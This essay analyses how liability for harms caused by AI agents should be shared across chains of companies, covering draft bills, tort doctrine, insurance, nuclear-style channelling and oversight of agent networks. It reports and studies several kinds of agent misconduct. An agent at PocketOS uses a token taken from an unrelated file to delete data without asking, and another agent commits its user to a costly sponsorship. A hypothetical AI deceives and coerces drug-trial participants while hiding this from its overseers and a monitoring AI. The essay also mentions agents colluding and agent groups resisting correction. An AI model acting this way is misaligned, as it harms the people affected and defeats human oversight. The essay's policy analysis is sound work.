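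- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

None of these is law. Some senators want broader liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports bipartisan support for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models.

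A rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft would probably help the rental firms, since they were third parties and nobody intended the deletion. It might not help PocketOS, which was using the agent and so may not count as a third party. It is also unclear who "the developer" is when Anthropic made the model and another company made the agent. And a law about developers would not encourage a cloud company to delay deletions, although Railway's delay was one of the cheapest and most effective precautions.

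### Finding where the agent left its instructions

The bills specify a responsible party in advance. *Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) proposes that courts instead read the record of what the user and the agent did together. It starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which explains acting together partly through plans that fit into one another. Yao uses the theory to identify the point at which an agent's actions departed from the task its user had authorised, without claiming that an AI shares plans in the way a colleague does.

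Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction and matches each to existing legal doctrines:

| Interaction | What happens | Closest doctrines |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The human controls each step | Defective products and failure to warn |
| Collaborative planning | The human sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, or the agent recommends a plan and the human carries it out | Control over independent contractors, professional malpractice, negligent misrepresentation |
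| Autonomous drift | The agent changes its subgoals or takes unvetted steps without checking with the human | An employee's "frolic and detour", strict product liability |

The phrase "frolic and detour" comes from cases about employees on errands. An employer is still liable for harm a delivery driver causes on a small detour, but not for harm he causes after abandoning the job for his own purposes. An employee on a frolic can be sued personally, but an AI agent has no money to pay damages, which is presumably why Yao pairs this doctrine with product liability for the developer.

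In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the agent to contact people but not to commit him to that payment. The log would record whether it ever asked him to approve the sponsorship. A single incident can also involve more than one kind of interaction, so courts would classify each stage separately.

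The PocketOS deletion began as collaborative planning, because a programmer set a routine task in staging and left the steps to the agent. It became drift when the agent took a token from an unrelated file and deleted a volume without asking. Under Yao's approach, liability for the deletion itself therefore shifts from PocketOS towards a developer. PocketOS would still have to explain why it left the token in that file.

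This approach is more precise than asking whether "the user" or "the AI company" was responsible, and it uses evidence that a court can read. But Yao's categories describe a relationship between a human and an AI system, so they don't settle how Anthropic and Cursor should divide the developer's share of responsibility. The log is also a poor guide to Railway's share, which rests mostly on something Railway had not built.

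Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent should verify the limits of its task, be open about what it does and doesn't know, check its course with the user as it works, and keep a log that investigators can use later. If this standard had applied in April, Cursor would have needed a good reason for running an irreversible command without asking. The standard might also reduce the incentive to keep poor records, because a missing log would be evidence of carelessness.

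### Cost, innovation and minor contributors

Under any of the fault-based rules, working out four companies' shares could easily cost more than the $100,000 in dispute. Each company needs lawyers, and someone has to reconstruct what its software did. Naming one party to pay the victim first avoids much of this expense, because companies with more money can argue about the shares later or agree on them in advance. It doesn't remove the cost of deciding whether an agent caused the loss at all.

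One objection is that companies may withhold useful agents if they must pay for every harm. This is most convincing when a product has large benefits that its maker can't charge for. The maker of a free tool that finds security flaws in other people's software, for example, would bear all the liability but receive little of the benefit. The costs of insurance and record-keeping would also burden small firms more than Anthropic or Google.

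Supporters of liability can reply that the harm has a cost whoever pays for it, and that leaving it with car-rental firms only makes agents look cheaper than they are. The present uncertainty doesn't help innovation either. Yao warns that developers who face radically unpredictable liability may hold back or move to friendlier jurisdictions. A firm can also insure more easily against a strict rule it understands than against a vague one. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes advocates who hope that liability will start a "race to the top" on safety, and concedes that they have a point, as earlier tort reformers did.

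Other critics think liability does too little. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that relying only on lawsuits after the event is inadequate for the most advanced AI, and in some respects perverse. He wants government institutions or neutral experts to check beforehand that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. Such checks can coexist with liability, since an inspector may miss a fault that a victim later discovers.

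Unfairness to minor contributors is mainly a problem with joint and several liability, because a company that was barely at fault can owe the whole loss if the others can't pay. The usual defence is that someone has to bear the unpaid part, and a company that did something wrong has a weaker claim to be spared than a customer who did nothing wrong. This defence is reasonable when the contributor was careless, but much less persuasive when the contributor is a small toolmaker whose only fault was a confusing line in its documentation.

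The 50% threshold that many US states set for joint liability protects minor contributors. In the example, though, no company reaches it, so the rental firms would again lose $20,000. In longer chains, fault is spread over more companies, so it is less likely that any of them will reach the threshold.

A named-party rule can be unfair to individuals too, if a company responds by naming an employee. SmarterArticles describes management guidance to make one human accountable for each agent, and warns that the employee may have signed off on a system they did not design and had little power to stop. A law can reduce this risk by requiring the company to pay, though it can't prevent the company from firing the employee.

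The EU's new directive offers small software companies a narrower form of protection. If a larger manufacturer builds a small company's component into its product, the two can agree that the manufacturer will not recover damages from the small company. The agreement binds only the two companies, so it doesn't affect the victim's rights. But a small toolmaker has to negotiate the agreement beforehand, and it can't do that with a company whose agent discovers its tool in the middle of a task.

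## Catastrophic harm, and whether a network is worse than a single developer

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company much less when the damages would exceed what it could pay. Railway or Anthropic could compensate a few car-rental firms, but no AI company could pay for a pandemic that its model helped to start. This limit applies to a chain of companies as well as to a single developer.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

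Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it would owe. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm has no more to lose than if the harm were $30,000. In his larger example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk and spend too little on running it safely.

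The same thing can happen to the three firms that could each spend $1 million on care. If two of them do, being careless gives the third a 6% risk of owing $90 million, an expected loss of $5.4 million. But if the third firm has only $10 million to lose, its expected loss from the same risk is $0.6 million. That is less than the cost of care, so the firm will be careless even if a court is certain to find it at fault.

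Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under negligence, spending the $1 million on care frees the third firm from liability, so the spending is worthwhile once the firm has about $16.7 million at stake. Under strict liability, the firm would still owe damages if an accident happened despite its care. The $1 million would cut its chance of ruin by only 2 percentage points, so the firm would need about $50 million at stake for the spending to be worthwhile. But negligence has this advantage only if the court's standard of care includes the precautions that matter, and nobody has much experience of which precautions matter for the most capable AI systems.

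### Why sharing matters less as the harm grows

Suppose three developers each have $50 billion to lose, are strictly liable, and split any damages equally. The table compares what each would lose with what one such developer would lose alone.

| Harm | A single developer loses | Each of three loses |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
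| $90 billion | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $50 billion | $50 billion |

In the first two rows, sharing cuts a developer's stake to a third. In the last row, sharing makes no difference, because a third of the bill is enough to bankrupt each developer. The single developer isn't well deterred either. It stands to lose a thirtieth of the harm, so it will take only precautions worth at least 30 times their cost.

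Dividing liability therefore weakens incentives most for moderate harms, which one company could pay for alone. Victims of a $90 billion accident might prefer three defendants to one, because three could together pay the full damages when one could not. This comparison assumes that each company in the chain is as rich as the single developer. Almost any serious accident would cause more damage than a toolmaker worth $2 million could pay for, and a chain may contain several such companies.

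In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil says that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. If that is right, how damages are divided is secondary for the most important part of the risk.

### What a chain can still neglect

Involving many companies can create dangers unrelated to how much each has to pay. One is that nobody is responsible for monitoring the whole system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case with three narrow systems, which plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. By repeatedly testing and revising compounds together, they might design dangerous ones far beyond the capabilities of any single system. Each developer could test its own product honestly and find nothing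 wrong.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may need to test their agents together, but they expect commercial secrecy to make this harder. They also think companies will readily build protocols that make agents more useful, but may build too few tools for monitoring and incident reporting. That seems likely, since a protocol attracts customers, while much of the benefit of a good incident report goes to other people.

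Warnings can also get lost, as they did inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Companies also have a reason not to warn each other, because a company that reports a danger creates evidence that it knew. This creates a conflict for the US government, which wants both liability and prompt disclosure. On 12 November, officials from the White House's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

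Near misses are easier still to overlook. Suppose an agent sends a dangerous command to another company's service, and the command fails only because the service is down. The service's engineers find one error among thousands, the operator finds an unfinished task, and the model developer may find nothing. Nobody sues, because the failed command caused no loss. A single developer running both the agent and the service would at least hold all the records, although the events at OpenAI suggest that it might still fail to connect them.

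These failures matter more when they could cause a catastrophe than when they lose bookings. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could fix its API and protect its customers from a repeat. A catastrophe might leave no chance to make such fixes afterward, so people have to learn mostly from warnings and near misses.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts use punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss, to charge for the risk of catastrophe. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one, the developer or deployer would also pay for that risk.

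In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky new drug and can't find enough volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that putting this system to work carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

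**0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion**

Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000. A large developer could pay this, unlike the damages for the catastrophe itself, so the threat of having to pay can influence what the developer does beforehand.

American law makes such an award difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the victim's loss. This one would be 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

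The 0.2% figure is also hard to defend. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who would prefer a regulator, but it doesn't make the figure more reliable. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that small harms correlated with catastrophic risks may be hard to find, and that such awards would send developers a very noisy signal.

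Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are rare. Suppose only one in ten systems this dangerous ends up in court. A developer deciding whether to use such a system would then expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Multiplying the award by ten to compensate would raise it to $20 billion, which would bankrupt many developers. Weil also concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer might train its system never to mislead volunteers in drug trials without making it any less likely to deceive people elsewhere.

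The scheme restores deterrence for a single developer, but in a chain it makes the division of liability matter again, because it replaces a harm nobody could pay for with a sum that several companies could share. If four companies split the $2 billion equally, each would face $500 million and would ignore most of the benefit of its own precautions, just as with middling harms. The scheme also increases the reward for hiding a near miss, because the drug trial would cost about 200 times as much once a court had recognised what it revealed.

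Some contributions to a harm would carry no liability. Weil describes a case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system causes harm. No court would hold Meta liable for that. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that courts may be unable to collect from foreign developers with few assets in the country, and that many governments will be immune.

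### Compulsory insurance

A law could require every company in the chain to insure against the harm it might do. Companies with few assets tend not to buy this insurance voluntarily. If a person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, he would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to bear.

Insurance can restore the incentive that the third firm lost. The firm has $10 million of its own, so suppose the law requires it to insure against the other $80 million in losses. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, it will charge a careless firm $4.8 million, which is 6% of $80 million, and a careful one next to nothing. A careless firm also expects to lose $0.6 million of its own money, so carelessness again costs it $5.4 million. It pays the premium before any accident, so it can't avoid that cost by going bankrupt afterwards.

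If the insurer can't tell whether the firm takes care, it charges the same premium either way, and care saves the firm at most $0.6 million. Insurance may then make matters worse. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that cover reduces what a careless party stands to lose, and that even paying the premium leaves it with less at stake. Insurers can easily check whether a safety device is present but find it harder to judge behaviour, such as how well a nuclear company trains its operators. An insurer could likewise check that a cloud service delays deletions, but it would find it much harder to observe whether a developer takes warnings seriously.

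Trout (2024) is more hopeful in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He expects insurers of rare, enormous accidents to do much of a regulator's work. They have too few past accidents to calculate prices from, so they would have to study how an accident could happen and inspect the companies they cover. They would also have to pool their funds to offer enough cover, so no insurer would worry about a competitor copying its safety research. American nuclear insurers already send specialist engineers to inspect plants.

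Trout adds that even well-meaning developers need this pressure, because those who succeed in a risky market are likely to be the ones who most underestimate the risk. A premium makes them pay for that risk this year, even if they dismiss it.

The industry could also insure itself. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer, owned by the leading AI companies, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Because each member's money would depend on the others' conduct, members would have a reason to ask about one another's near misses. The arrangement would help less with toolmakers or operators that were not members.

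All of these schemes need somebody willing to sell the cover, but *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back. Weil would accept that a developer should not be allowed to deploy a dangerous system if it can't convince an insurer to cover it or find investors to put up the money instead. That makes insurers licensing authorities, and they may refuse safe systems because they don't understand them. Nor could any insurer pay for a $1.5 trillion accident. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* considers making the government the insurer of last resort, but observes that governments are judgment-proof too if the risk is to humanity's survival.

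### What nuclear law does about many hands

A reactor has many suppliers, and an accident could involve a faulty valve, a design error and a tired worker. Nuclear law avoids much of the argument over who was at fault by sending every claim to the company that operates the plant, a technique known as channelling. The Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, makes the operator the only party that victims can hold liable. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gets a similar result by having the operator's insurance cover whoever turns out to be responsible.

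Channelling means suppliers don't each have to insure against the same disaster. The operator also knows in advance that it will be liable for its suppliers' mistakes, so it has a reason to check their work.

In return, the law limits what the operator owes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which considers civil nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, explains that Price-Anderson caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three layers of cover under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. These add up to €1.5 billion, which would cover little of the damage from a major accident.

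Trout would apply this approach to the developers of the most advanced AI models. They alone would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap, for events that caused catastrophic losses or "easily could have". He argues that developers are best placed to prevent such accidents, increasingly so as their models act more independently. He defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway, so the law can set the cap above that limit and require insurance to cover the difference. He thinks raising the cap beyond about $200 billion would lead companies to reduce their activity rather than take more care.

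Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so a regulator can require it while the public bears the remaining risk. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A liability cap is better suited to a law meant to compensate victims than to one meant to prevent accidents.

A more practical problem is that a chain of agents may have no single developer. A nuclear plant has a fence around it and one licensed operator, who is known before anything goes wrong. If agents running on four companies' models find one another during a task and cause a disaster together, "the developer" could be any of the four. Channelling would work well for the attack on Hugging Face, but it was hardly necessary there. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also foresees disputes over what counts as an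 "AI incident", which would be worse when the harm builds up through thousands of ordinary transactions.

### A duty to watch the whole

Regulation has one clear advantage over damages: it applies before an accident, when the company still has something to lose. A regulator can refuse a licence to a firm with $10 million as easily as to one with $50 billion. But Shavell notes that the regulator has to know which precautions to demand, and that a company that follows the rules has no reason to ask whether its activity is worth the remaining risk. Weil adds that rules spread known precautions well but are poor at making companies look for new ones.

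For a chain of agents, the most useful rule might be one that makes somebody responsible for overseeing the whole chain, since otherwise nobody is. Whoever has this duty would need to know which agents are connected, receive warnings from all of their owners, test combinations of agents, and be able to stop them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose many of the measures this would require. They suggest tying each agent's identity to a legal owner, recording transactions in logs that nobody can alter, and installing "circuit breakers" that slow or halt activity when it becomes erratic. Several independent overseers would have the authority to investigate and intervene. Some of the triggers would stay secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

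It is less clear who should have the duty. The maker of an orchestrator can watch the tools the orchestrator calls but not what happens beyond them. A company that runs a directory or marketplace for agents sees more of the network, but it has a reason not to interrupt activity that earns it money. A public regulator has no such conflict, though it would need access to records that companies now keep from one another.

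The nuclear industry offers an encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants and share what they learned. Trout recounts that when one company ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sending them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs. The institute could do this because it knew the plants, the industry feared that one company's accident would discredit them all, and a regulator with real power backed it. An AI equivalent would need all of that and would also have to cover companies that don't think of themselves as part of the AI industry, such as Railway.

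Penalties for neglecting the duty could fall on a person as well as a company. Shavell includes criminal liability among his remedies because people who can't pay may still fear prison. Penalizing a person is safe only if they have real control over the system. Otherwise the law would deliberately create a crumple zone, in which someone takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

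### One general system or a network of lesser agents

Most plans for holding an advanced AI developer to account are designed for one company with one very capable system. Tomašev and colleagues describe an alternative, "patchwork AGI", in which a network of agents together has artificial general intelligence (the ability to do any task people routinely do) that no agent has alone. On a small scale, one agent might ask a second to find a company's filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend, and then write a financial report that none of the four could have produced alone.

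They give two main reasons to expect a patchwork. The first is that the models of 2025 had uneven skills and could manage only software tasks that take a person under three hours. This reason has weakened, because the best models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. The second is that a cheap specialist is often good enough, and businesses won't pay for a more powerful model than they need. This may well lead to large networks of agents, but a network won't necessarily become generally capable before any single model does.

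If a network of agents caused catastrophic harm, a court or regulator might have nobody to address. When a single developer is responsible, a government knows whom to question and order to stop, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. To stop a network, it would have to stop every part, including work that one agent had passed to another company's agent. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that gradually shift users' political opinions, though each is designed only to increase engagement or filter out unwelcome posts. Every owner could truthfully say that its program had no political purpose.

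It's also possible that no one noticed the network crossing a threshold. A developer can detect this in a single model by testing it before release, but a patchwork of agents may have no clear moment of arrival, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may not recognise it immediately. They suggest monitoring which tasks groups of agents can do that their members can't, and looking for clusters of agents that persistently work together. Hammond and colleagues note that this may require information about deployed agents that outsiders, and even other model providers, don't have.

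The case for preferring the network starts from the same fact, that its parts have different owners. To use one another's services, the parts have to exchange messages, which other people can record, price, delay or block. It is harder to do this to the internal workings of one large model. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that a network may prove a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI.

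That claim is about a network designed to be governed, with verified owners, shared logs and controlled contact with the outside world. Agents that meet through today's open protocols have little of this, and the protocols are designed to keep much of the agents' work private. Tomašev and colleagues also say that many of their measures are not yet fully developed, and that the problem of many hands makes accountability difficult in large systems. The designers of such a market would also face commercial pressure to loosen its controls, because safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, and most of a market's value comes from the outside contact that makes it dangerous.

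Separate companies can also check one another. Suppose reviewers at three companies each miss one dangerous plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous plan in a thousand will get past all three. If they rely on copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, one in ten will get past them, the same as with a single reviewer. How closely a network matches either case depends on how many different models it runs on. Hammond and colleagues expect failures to become more correlated as agents become interconnected, and they warn that agents trained in the same way may be able to collude.

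A network may also be easier to regulate, because a company that alone controlled an AGI might be too important to punish. A government could depend on its services, fear losing them to a rival country, or take over the company and so make it immune from lawsuits. In a network, a regulator could exclude one careless company and let the others carry on. But penalties are more likely to bankrupt small companies than to deter them, and some members of a network can also be powerful. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a group of agents could amass enough resources to resist correction, and that whoever took control of the central oversight system could disable it or turn it against others.

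In practice the two possibilities may overlap. If thousands of small companies ran agents on models from three or four developers, a regulator could still deal with those developers, and each developer could correct a shared fault in its model everywhere at once. But a developer could not fix a failure caused by interactions between agents this way, and having many customers would not make a developer any less important to protect from punishment. A network built on many independent models would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

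Very little of this has been tested. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of advanced AI agents forming a collective agent. The agents on OpenAI's message board have since come close to doing so, but one company owned them all, so their case doesn't show whether regulators could handle a network with many owners. No one has compared how readily governments punish one dominant AI company with how readily they punish a group of smaller ones.

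Regulators could test fairly cheaply whether agents are harder to trace and stop when they belong to several companies. They could release a harmless task that spreads across several companies' agents and time how long an investigator takes to identify every owner and stop the work. Repeating the exercise with the same number of agents at one developer would show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of companies.
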